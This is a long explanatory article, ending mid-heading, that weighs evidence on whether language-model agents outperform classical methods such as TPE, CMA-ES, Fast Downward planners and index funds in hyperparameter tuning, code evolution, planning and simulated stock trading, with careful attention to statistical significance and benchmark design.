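The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) splits the finished trials into a good group, such as the best fifth, and the rest. It then tends to try values that are common in the good group and rare in the other. Suppose learning rates near 0.03 occur in 40% of the good trials and 10% of the rest, a ratio of 4, while rates near 0.1 occur in 10% of the good trials and 30% of the rest, a ratio of one third. TPE will mostly try rates near 0.03.

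CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) treats each combination of settings as a point in space and draws candidates from a cloud around a central point. After some trials, it moves the centre towards the best candidates and adjusts the cloud's width and shape. If deeper networks do well only with lower learning rates, the cloud stretches in that direction, so later candidates tend to change both settings together.

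All three methods need a person to list the settings and their ranges first.

### Autoresearch

In autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a language model edits the training script itself. After each edit, the software runs the script for five minutes, keeps the change if the score improves, and otherwise restores the previous version. The model then receives the result and proposes another change. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar loop that allows one idea per experiment and stops after about 15 experiments without progress. According to *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026), the main difference from the older methods is that the agent can modify any of the code instead of choosing from a fixed set of configurations.

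Karpathy's script trains a small language model and scores it in bits per byte, roughly the number of bits the model would need to store each byte of new text if used for compression, so lower is better. The original script scores about 0.991, and an agent lowered this to about 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials. Without results from a tuning tool on the same task, nobody could tell whether the agent had done well.

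### Nine methods on one script

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing comparison by testing nine methods on Karpathy's script. They gave each method 24 hours of training time and ran it three times. Eight methods chose values for the same 14 settings, while the ninth, a code-editing agent like Karpathy's, could change anything in the script.

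Four of the nine methods were classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, which uses decision trees to predict how well a combination of settings will do. Four relied on a language model, including two versions of LLAMBO, in which the language model makes the predictions. The ninth, Centaur, was a hybrid. Most of the language-model methods used Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-size open model, and the researchers also tried some of them with Claude Opus 4.6.

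| Method | Average best score | Standard deviation | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
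| LLAMBO, original design | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, later version | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings, Qwen | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

The agent limited to the 14 settings did worse than random search and hardly improved on the original script. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models are most useful when they complement classical optimisers rather than replace them.

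The researchers attribute much of the difference to trials running out of memory. A graphics processor has a fixed amount of memory, and a trial crashes if the network is too large or processes too much text at once. TPE and CMA-ES steered away from the combinations of settings that crashed. LLAMBO's language model received a record of earlier trials, but its trials still crashed about as often as randomly chosen ones.

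But crashes explain less than this suggests. Each crash took under 30 seconds, so random search still completed about 250 trials, compared with about 280 for TPE. SMAC crashed more than twice as often as CMA-ES but had a slightly better average. The agent limited to 14 settings almost never crashed but came last, because it made tiny changes and stayed close to where it started. Avoiding crashes evidently wasn't enough without a good way to choose among the combinations that worked.

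### How firm the result is

TPE's lead over the code-editing agent with Opus is 0.0002, about a tenth of the standard deviation between repeats. With three runs each, the 95% confidence interval runs from the agent being about 0.005 better to about 0.006 worse. The study therefore doesn't show that TPE beats this agent. The interval is also too wide to establish a tie, since TPE improved on the original script by only 0.014. The Opus agent had a better average than SMAC and CMA-ES too, but not significantly.

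The evidence that the agent limited to 14 settings lost to TPE is much stronger, because the gap is 0.0136. But that agent used a mid-size model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the result may not apply to a more capable model.

The test's design helped the classical tools in one way and the agent in another. The researchers extracted the 14 settings from the script automatically but chose the ranges by hand. For example, they let the number of layers vary from 4 to 24, when the original script had 8. These ranges kept the classical tools away from many hopeless values, while the code-editing agent had no such limits. The 24-hour limit helped the agent because it counted only training time, not the time the language model spent computing. TPE needs very little computing to pick its next candidate, whereas Opus had to write a complete new script about 300 times in each run.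 The agent would have had fewer trials if the limit had included that time.

For tuning this particular script, TPE looks like the better choice because it is free and did about as well as the agents, though the user has to choose the search ranges first. However, the study covers only one task, and its agents could not look up papers or documentation, which current coding agents often can.

### Centaur

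Centaur combines CMA-ES with a language model. Each trial works as follows:

1. CMA-ES draws a candidate from its cloud.
2. In about 70% of trials, the software tests that candidate unchanged.
3. In the other 30%, the language model receives the candidate, a description of the cloud, the five best combinations so far and the last 20 results. It can accept the candidate or replace it. Qwen3.5-27B replaced it every time.
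4. The software trains the network for five minutes and records the score.
5. CMA-ES updates its cloud with the score, even if the language model chose the settings.

In one trial, CMA-ES suggested batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and also chose a design that needs less memory. The result was the best of the run up to that point. But over the whole run, the language model's suggestions made up 32% of the trials and only 25% of the improvements.

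Centaur's best average, 0.9739 with Opus, is 0.0029 better than TPE's. With three repeats each, even this gap isn't statistically significant on a standard test (p is about 0.1). One run of CMA-ES alone reached 0.9741 and another finished at 0.9829, so Centaur's clearest benefit may be consistency.

The hybrid also may not need a model as strong as Opus. A Qwen model with only 0.8 billion parameters scored 0.9744 when it handled 10% of the trials. Giving the language model too much control worsened the score, to 0.9902 when Qwen3.5-27B handled 80% of the trials. Each of these two scores comes from only two runs.

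### Later tests

Language models do worst when their general knowledge doesn't help. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) tested them on 48 abstract mathematical functions. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat CMA-ES on 12 functions when both had 50 trials, but on only five when both had 100. The extra trials helped CMA-ES more because it could keep adapting the distribution it samples from.

An agent can avoid this weakness by calling a classical optimiser as a tool. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent, Sara, built at Meta. Its optimiser predicts the scores of untested settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Sara can accept the optimiser's suggestion, ask for others or choose something else.

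With Claude Opus 4.8, Sara roughly matched Ax, an established classical optimiser, on abstract functions. It did much better than Ax on four simulated chemical reactions, which were described to it in words. For one reaction, the median shortfall from the best possible yield was 7.4 points for Ax and 0.3 for Sara. It was 38.8 points for LLAMBO, which used the same language model without a classical optimiser. On three neural-network tuning tasks, Sara's advantage over Ax was small.

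Sara could use the information in the description and Ax could not, although an engineer who read it could have narrowed Ax's ranges. Centaur also received the descriptions but did badly, and on two of the three neural-network tasks it did worse than a method that spreads its trials evenly over the ranges. Brunzema and colleagues were testing their own system against a rival, but the result is a reason not to assume that Centaur's success on Karpathy's script will carry over to other tasks.

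Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentHPOBench* that agents working without a classical optimiser clearly outperformed random search and TPE on 30 tuning tasks, with five attempts allowed at each. A score of 0 matches the starting configuration, and 1 matches the published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.41 and GPT-5.5 0.31, while random search averaged −0.03 and TPE −0.11.

However, the benchmark scores only the fifth attempt, whereas a user would keep the best of the five. An agent can return to its best settings at the end, but random search's fifth attempt is another random draw, and TPE usually needs more than five trials before its estimates are useful. Both are therefore weak baselines here. The agents' advantage could still be real for someone limited to five training runs, because background knowledge matters most when there are few results to learn from.

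### Changing the architecture

A tuning tool can search only the options it is given, so agents might gain more by redesigning the network. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) supports this argument with 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. Agents built on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed the experiments over 27 days, using software that Li developed.

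Li divided the variation in scores between architecture and other settings. Architecture means the choice of existing model to extract information from the video frames and the kind of network that then processed it. In 838 experiments run after the last bug fix, architecture accounted for 94% of the variation. When Li used equal numbers of experiments from each architecture, architecture's share fell to 50%.

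That is good evidence that architecture mattered on this task, but not that agents are good at choosing it, because random choices can produce the same pattern. In Li's check on a second set of videos, which used 31 random configurations and no agent, architecture accounted for 75% of the variation.

Li also compared the agents with random search. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985 and random search's was 0.965. But Li began counting the agents' experiments after the last bug fix, when the agents already had thousands of earlier results and had found the best video model, whereas random search started with no earlier results. Random search also drew from a list that included the architectures, so the comparison did not test whether agents gain by going beyond such a list. Li used TPE only to choose among experiments that the agents had already designed, and never ran it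 from scratch.

The agents did go beyond the original list once, by combining three models that extract information from frames, and the best version ranked tenth. People's debugging probably mattered more. The best score rose from 0.848 to 0.925 over the few days in which they fixed four bugs. (Li must have measured the 0.985 differently, since 0.925 was the best score of the whole project.)

Tests of newer models provide better evidence. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The agents had four hours to improve the training method in each of ten research projects. The original method scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 adjusted things like hyperparameters and the length of training without changing how the model learns, and averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed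 something more basic, such as the goal of training, and averaged 0.226.

Part of that gap may be due to the agents rather than the type of change, because agents with more reasoning effort made basic changes more often. The agents were also compared with the project's original method, not with a tuning tool. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on Karpathy's script with a model from late 2026.

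Architecture changes can help without being inventive. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could improve on the best published model in all 20 of its scientific benchmarks, mostly through routine tuning and changes of architecture. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the score for finding cones in images of Mars from 16.5 to 30.4 by replacing the object detector with another well-known one. A tuning tool could have made the same change only if somebody had included the second detector among its options.

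### Code evolution against repeated sampling

In code evolution, a language model searches for programs that solve a problem by rewriting existing ones. Software tests the results, and the better or more unusual programs become the starting point for the next round. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has improved several mathematical results this way. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system of the same kind.

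*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested whether evolutionary search was necessary. The simplest method prompts a language model for a program many times and keeps the best one. A second method works in rounds, showing the model earlier programs and asking for more. These earlier programs are chosen at random from those that ran without errors, regardless of score.

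With $20 per problem and models from the same Gemini 2.5 family, the method with rounds matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. Plain repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on only four problems and AlphaEvolve on only two. The researchers could afford just one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have affected the exact counts. Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, so a bias against it is unlikely.

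How people set up a problem mattered more than the search method. On one problem, AlphaEvolve and all three tested methods improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem so that the search covered more possibilities, all three tested methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large. ShinkaEvolve also did better with expert advice in its instructions, finding its best known arrangement of circles in a square in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it.

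Repeated sampling uses a language model to write every program it tests, so it is a simpler AI baseline rather than an incumbent tool. Gideoni and colleagues therefore show that much of the software built around the language model may be unnecessary, but they do not show that the model itself is unnecessary. Testing that would require a comparison with a method that uses no language model, such as a mathematician working with ordinary optimisation software.

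Some extra spending on the AI system improves results. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent that produced fewer, more expensive programs beat a code-evolution system that produced many cheap ones, at the same total cost of about $392. The benefit seems to come from better individual programs rather than more elaborate ways of combining them. *AGL-SKILL* (2026) used coding agents to improve other AI agents and found that additions such as helper agents brought no consistent gain over a plain coding agent. Raising the budget from $5 to $25 a run improved the score by only 0.03 on average.

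## Planning problems: language models against classical planners

A tuning tool looks for one good combination of settings, while a planner looks for a sequence of actions in which each step makes the next one possible. Computer scientists have written planning programs for more than 50 years. In 2023, language models did much worse than these programs. By 2026, a language model was solving slightly more tasks than the best planner in the same test.

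### A delivery as a planning problem

Suppose a truck is at a depot, and a parcel at a farm has to reach a shop. Roads run from the depot to the farm and to a port, and from the farm to the shop. A planning problem has four parts:

- the objects, here the truck, the parcel and the four places
- the actions, here driving, loading and unloading, each with conditions and effects (the truck can load the parcel only if both are in the same place, and afterwards the parcel is in the truck)
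- the starting situation
- the goal

One valid plan is to drive to the farm, load the parcel, drive to the shop and unload. Somebody has to write the problem in a formal language, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A program called a validator can then check any plan by following it step by step.

This problem has only 20 possible situations, because the truck can be in four places and the parcel in five, counting the truck. With ten parcels there are 39 million situations, and with 20 there are about 381 trillion, so a planner can't examine them all. It uses a heuristic, a quick estimate of how many actions are left. A simple heuristic counts two actions for each waiting parcel, one for each parcel in the truck, and one for each other place the truck has to visit. The estimate starts at 4. Driving to the farm lowers it to 3 and driving to the port leaves it at 4, so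 the planner explores the farm first. If that route fails, it goes back to the most promising unexplored situation.

General-purpose planners such as Fast Downward derive their heuristics from the PDDL files, so they can attempt new problems. They return only valid plans. If no plan exists, a planner can in principle prove it by checking every possibility, but it may run out of time or memory first.

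### The planner's early wins

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld, in which a robot arm restacks blocks one at a time. GPT-4 solved about 34% of the 600 tasks, which had three to five blocks each. It averaged about 12% across all the kinds of problem in the study. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, it solved at most 9% of the Blocksworld tasks. Disguising the names makes no difference to a classical planner, because it never uses their meaning.

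A year later, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, on the same 600 tasks. o1-preview solved 97.8% of them, but only 52.8% when the names were disguised. Fast Downward solved all 600 in both versions. It averaged about a quarter of a second per task on a personal computer, at practically no cost, while o1-preview took 40 seconds and cost about 42 cents. o1-preview solved 24% of 110 larger tasks, which had six to 20 blocks. When the researchers made 100 tasks impossible, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote full but useless plans for 54.

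Goebel and Zips got a similar result in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), which tested nine models on 93 tasks from older planning competitions. The two best models each solved 63% of the tasks and Fast Downward solved all but two, so on this evidence there was no reason to replace a working planner with one of these models.

### A new contest on 360 tasks

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) overturned the finding that planners solve far more tasks than language models. They updated the paper in 2026 with newer models. They generated 360 new tasks, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The tasks came from eight domains (families of problems with the same rules) used in the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 45 tasks in each. They were far harder than the early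 ones, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld.

The researchers ran three planners: LAMA, which many earlier studies had used, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planner had 30 minutes per task, one processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory. Each language model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes, and had one attempt to write a complete plan. The models had no tools and took no actions, so they weren't working as agents. A validator checked every plan.

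Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, Scorpion Maidu 234, DecStar 227, GPT-5 205 and LAMA 204. GPT-3.5 solved none. The totals hide large differences between domains:

| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Paint floor tiles in a pattern | 21 | 25 | 18 |
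| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images on a planet | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Corrêa and Seipp helped to build Scorpion Maidu, so they had no obvious reason to favor the model that beat it. But Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is not statistically significant (p is above 0.2 no matter how much the two sets of solved tasks overlap). The study also left out two of the competition's domains, and including them could have put Scorpion Maidu ahead. The results are strong evidence that the best model had caught up with the planner but only weak evidence that it had overtaken it.

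In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate, picking up spanners on the way. Each spanner can tighten only one nut, and a worker who arrives with too few can't go back for more. A general-purpose heuristic can easily fail to detect this, so the planner wastes time searching routes that can no longer reach the goal. Picking up every spanner on the way avoids the problem, and Gemini solved all 45 tasks. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models did especially well in domains with repetitive patterns of action, such as Spanner and Childsnack.

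Miconic has no such trap, because a lift can always go back for a passenger, and all three planners solved every task. But the plans can be very long. LAMA's longest had 1,438 steps, and a language model has to write out every step without a mistake. If it got each step right 99.9% of the time, a plan of 1,000 steps would be valid 37% of the time. Length can't be the whole explanation, because some Blocksworld plans were nearly as long and Gemini beat the planners there.

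The planners also had different strengths. DecStar did better than Scorpion Maidu at Childsnack and Spanner, and LAMA did better than Scorpion Maidu at Rovers, so the planners between them must have solved at least 253 tasks, more than Gemini did. Scorpion Maidu and Gemini between them must have solved at least 279. Someone who has both can run both and use the validator to identify any plan that works.

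### Replacing the names with random strings

To test how much the models relied on the meaning of words, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the PDDL files with a random string, so a truck might become "xq7" and driving "bz41". Gemini's total fell from 245 to 231, just below Scorpion Maidu's, and GPT-5's fell from 205 to 152.

Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised the domain despite the disguised names, for example identifying Sokoban from the grid and the pushing. It did this in four of the eight domains, where it may have remembered similar problems from its training. But it lost seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the other four, so recognising the domain doesn't seem to explain its success. This is a big change from 2023, when disguised names ruined GPT-4's results.

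### Hardware and energy

The planners used far less computing power than the language models. Each planner ran on a single processor core and, when it solved a task, typically did so within seconds. The language models ran on clusters of graphics processors. DeepSeek-R1, which solved only 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory, about 125 times the memory each planner was allowed. Corrêa and colleagues say that the models use orders of magnitude more energy, but give no measurements.

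The two sides therefore had unequal resources. A company with a hard problem could let a planner run overnight on a machine with far more memory. That might not help much, because the number of situations grows so quickly, but the study didn't test it. The study also didn't include specialised routing software, which a delivery company is more likely to own than a general-purpose planner.

### Finding the shortest plan

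In this contest any valid plan counted, even one with unnecessary steps. In optimal planning, the planner must find a plan with the lowest possible cost, which is much harder. A validator can confirm that a plan works, but not that every lower-cost plan fails. A language model may happen to write an optimal plan, but it can't guarantee that the plan is optimal. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage here.

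Optimal planners often use A\*, a search method that always explores the situation with the lowest total of steps taken so far plus estimated steps left. If the estimate, called a heuristic, is never too high, the first plan A\* returns is as short as possible, because every unexplored route would need at least as many steps. A heuristic that overestimates even once can lead A\* to a plan that is longer than necessary, and the error may go unnoticed.

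*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to use a language model without losing this guarantee. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a heuristic for each domain and a mathematical proof that the heuristic never overestimates, which was then checked with the proof software Lean. This took about 70 minutes and $17 per domain. A\* could then use the heuristic on any number of tasks without calling the model again.

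With five minutes per task, LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. Most of the gain came from Spanner, where LeanPlan solved 72 tasks and Scorpion 30, because the model's heuristic tested for too few spanners. Scorpion solved more tasks in four of the ten domains. In three new domains that the model could not have seen in training, LeanPlan solved 67 tasks and Scorpion 51.

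Similar hybrids exist for problems in which any valid plan will do. In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rules for each domain that mark where a search is needed. A simple search program that followed these rules solved 1,709 of 1,890 tasks, more than LAMA and two other planners, and usually took less than a second. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model write a program for a whole domain, with a proof that it solves every task that meets certain conditions. They succeeded in 12 domains.

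A language model can also reduce the work of setting up a planner by translating a problem, such as a company's deliveries, into PDDL. In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote PDDL files from plain-English descriptions, tested and corrected them, and a planner then used them to find a plan. This approach solved 89.6% of 106 problems, while language models that planned directly from the same descriptions solved at most 74.5%. The agent may still misunderstand a description, in which case the planner returns a valid plan for the wrong problem.

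### How the choice of problems decides the result

*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a far bigger win for a language model. GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld tasks, while Fast Downward solved 13, or 27%. In Grippers, where a robot carries objects between rooms, GPT-5.2 solved 48 tasks and Fast Downward solved seven. The same planner had solved all 600 Blocksworld tasks in 2024.

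Fan and colleagues say they deliberately chose very complex problems to stress the planners. They also stopped each planner after 300 seconds, a sixth of the time Corrêa and colleagues allowed. GPT-5.2 took about 102 seconds per task, so the limit didn't affect it. Fast Downward's average time in Blocksworld was 218 seconds, almost exactly what it would be if the planner had solved 13 tasks instantly and run out of time on the other 35. The Grippers figures fit the same pattern. Fast Downward apparently either solved a task much faster than GPT-5.2 or ran out of time, and the choice of problems determined how often each happened.

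The experiment shows that GPT-5.2 solves some problems that Fast Downward doesn't, but not how common such problems are in practice. If 90% of a company's problems were like the 600 small ones and 10% were like these 48, Fast Downward would solve about 93% of the total. That share also depends on the search method the user chooses, because Fast Downward runs out of time much sooner when it looks for the shortest plan than when it accepts any plan.

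The choice of test tasks can also work against language models. *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on Transport tasks from two task generators. The model's success rate fell to nearly zero on large tasks from one generator but stayed above 75% on tasks from the other. Both sets of tasks had the same rules, so a researcher could have reported either result as the model's ability to plan deliveries.

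### Results with a date on them

The reversal happened within months. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI's version number dates to April 2025, solved 20 of the 360 tasks, and GPT-5, dated to August 2025, solved 205. If a company had rejected language models for planning that spring on good evidence, that evidence would have been out of date by autumn.

Recent papers don't always test recent models. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) was published in October 2026 but tested older models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan in advance. Agents that acted one step at a time solved at most 40%, because they rarely checked the current situation and one illegal action ended the attempt. Acting should not have made them worse, since they could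 have written a plan first and then followed it. This is a useful warning about how people build agents, but the 78% is weak evidence about current models. Similarly, *A complementary study on PlanGPT* (Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier, 2026) found a language model no better than a planner's quick greedy search, but the model was small and based on the design of GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

Progress may also be uneven. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found that larger models were better at judging whether a single action was possible, but hardly better at judging whether a goal could be reached. They tested only open models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the leading models may not have this weakness. Nobody seems to have published results on the 360 tasks for the leading models of late 2026, which may already be able to solve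 well over Gemini's 245.

Language models' low success rates from 2023 and 2024 are out of date, so a report that a model lost to an older tool should give the model's name and release date as well as the date of the paper. But the findings about classical planners still hold, since they run on one processor core and return only valid plans.

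## Trading stocks: agents against index funds and fixed rules

No validator can check a decision to buy a stock the way one can check a delivery plan. A good return may come from skill, luck or a rising market. Comparing the agent with tools that make no forecasts helps to tell these apart.

### The tools an agent would replace

An index fund holds all the stocks in an index, such as the large American companies in the S&P 500, in proportion to each company's size. It costs little to run and is hard to beat. 凤凰网's *散户的外挂来了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on amateurs who trade with AI, notes that most professional managers fail to beat the market over the long run. Most people who trade individual stocks lose money or underperform, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026).

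An equal-weight portfolio puts the same amount of money into every stock on a list. If an agent has to choose from that list, the equal-weight portfolio shows what it could have earned without choosing.

A trend-following rule buys stocks that have been rising and sells them when they stop. In a common version, a script holds a stock while its average price over the last 50 days is above its average over the last 200.

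### Exposure and alpha

A portfolio's market exposure, or beta, is how far it tends to move when the market moves by 1%. Alpha is the return left over after accounting for that exposure.

Suppose safe government bills pay 4% and the stock market returns 12%, which is 8 points more. An agent that keeps half its money in stocks and half in bills has a beta of about 0.5. Without any skill it should earn 4 + 0.5 × 8, or 8%. If it earns 9%, its alpha is 1 point, even though it trailed the index fund by 3 points.

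Now suppose the market falls by 16%, which is 20 points worse than bills. The same agent should lose 6%. If it loses 7%, it has beaten the index fund by 9 points, but its alpha is −1. A portfolio split evenly between an index fund and bills would have done better, losing 6%.

Researchers often account for other exposures in the same way, such as exposure to small or fast-growing companies. An agent that buys mostly technology stocks will do well whenever the technology sector does, even if it chooses badly among them.

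### Six models in three markets

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six language models in three periods of the US stock market: a rally from January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Each agent started with $100,000 of simulated money and could hold up to ten stocks from a list of 56 large companies. After every fifth trading day, it received prices, market indicators and up to three recent headlines per company, and replied with its orders. The simulation filled the orders at the next morning's prices and deducted trading costs.

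Wang ran this test 91 times, partly because the same model can trade differently each time. In 48 of the runs, codes replaced the companies' names and the dates, so the models could not easily recall what had happened. The table shows the average returns in those runs beside three baselines.

| | 2026 rally | 2022 falling market | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
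| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | −3.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | −5.3% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | −8.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | 10.6% |
| S&P 500 index fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| Equal-weight portfolio | 11.4% | −12.4% | 40.1% |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |

In 2026 the index fund beat every model's average, and only two of the 31 individual runs beat the fund. In 2022 all six models lost less than the fund, but mainly because they had only 44% of their money in stocks on an average day.

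They timed the 2020 crash badly. On average, they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

Wang accounted for exposure to the market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. Together, these four exposures explained 78% of the return in the median run. No run had a statistically significant alpha, but that alone is weak evidence because a year is a short record. In a typical run, alpha had to reach about 14 points a year to be significant. An alpha of five points, which would be outstanding for a fund manager, would usually have gone undetected.

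Across all 91 runs, alpha averaged −2.3 points a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7 to 0.1, so the agents' choices probably added nothing and may have reduced returns.

The individual trades also show no clear evidence of skill. For each of the 9,101 purchases and sales, Wang swapped the stock for a random one from the same sector on the same day, 1,000 times. Agents without skill would average the 50th percentile of these random choices. These agents averaged the 54th, a difference that luck could explain. The stocks they sold beat the index fund by 0.32 points over the next five days, so the agents tended to sell too early.

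### The trend rule and the choice of baseline

The trend rule earned more than any run of any model in 2020 and 2026. But in 2022, five of the six models did better on average, so Wang's main finding that the rule made more money than every agent holds for two of the three periods.

The rule's success also partly reflects hindsight. Wang tested five textbook trading rules, and the other four trailed the index fund in 2026, with one losing 6.5%. An investor in January could not have known which rule to pick. An index fund doesn't require that choice, so I think it matters more that the agents trailed the fund than that they trailed the best rule.

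The list of stocks also favored the agents, because it contains 56 of today's largest companies and leaves out those that were large in 2020 but have since shrunk. This made almost any choice from the list look good in 2020. If the three periods had followed one another, the index fund would have gained about 7%, and five of the six models would have beaten it. But the equal-weight portfolio would have gained about 37%, slightly more than the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and far more than the other five. The equal-weight portfolio is the fairer comparison over the whole span because it draws on the same favorable list as the agents.

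### Headlines that arrive too early

A backtest replays past prices to see what a strategy would have earned. Many backtests match each headline to prices from the same day, which can show profits that nobody could have made.

Suppose a stock closes at $100 at 4 p.m. and the company announces excellent profits five minutes later. The next morning the stock opens at $103, and it ends the day at $102.90. A backtest that matches news to prices by date lets the strategy buy at $100, before the announcement, and reports a gain of 2.9%. A trader who read the headline and bought when the market opened would have paid $103 and lost about 0.1%.

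Wang measured this effect with a simple rule that used no AI. The rule bought a stock for one day after a headline reported better results than expected or a better outlook, and bet on a fall after the opposite. On the 2026 data, with headlines matched by date, it earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) per trade, or $32 on a $10,000 trade. When the rule could use each headline only from its minute of publication and traded at the next opening price, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

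The difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the market closed. When matched by date, trades on these headlines earned 103 basis points per trade, while the remaining trades lost money on average.

The agents received their headlines at the right time but got no measurable benefit from them. The five models that traded regularly all preferred stocks with good news. But when Wang withheld the headlines from two of the models, their returns changed by only −0.3 points on average (95% interval −3.4 to 2.7). Giving them another company's headlines made no significant difference either. These intervals don't rule out a modest benefit, and an agent that could trade within minutes might get more from the news, because prices had mostly adjusted by the next morning.

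### Backtests that agents won

JPMorgan reported a better result for agents that its strategists built to shift money between stocks and bonds. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) reports that eight agents beat both the traditional portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds and the bank's own rules-based model. 李's *AI基金经理更厉害？* reports that the best agent beat the 60/40 portfolio by 0.7 percentage points a year over 20 simulated years, with smaller swings. At that rate, an investor who would otherwise earn 7% a year would end up with about 14% more money.

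This is a proper comparison with two existing tools, but the bank warned against taking it as evidence that AI can keep beating the market, because the agents had not made real trades. One reason for caution is memory, since a recent language model has read about the crashes of 2008 and 2020 and the recoveries that followed.

Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how particular stocks had moved during 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Yet showing the model the companies' real names did not improve its forecasts for the same period, so memory doesn't always inflate backtest results, but nobody can assume that it hasn't. The same doubt applies to longer tests, such as the one in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which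 uses two decades of data.

An agent can beat the index by a wide margin mostly because of its market and style exposure. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes a Tsinghua University test in which models traded Chinese stocks, with the identities hidden, from the start of 2024 to April 2026. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3%, compared with 36.9% for the main index, while Kimi lost 24.2%. According to Wang, the Tsinghua team found that most of the agents' earnings came from such exposure.

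### Following written rules

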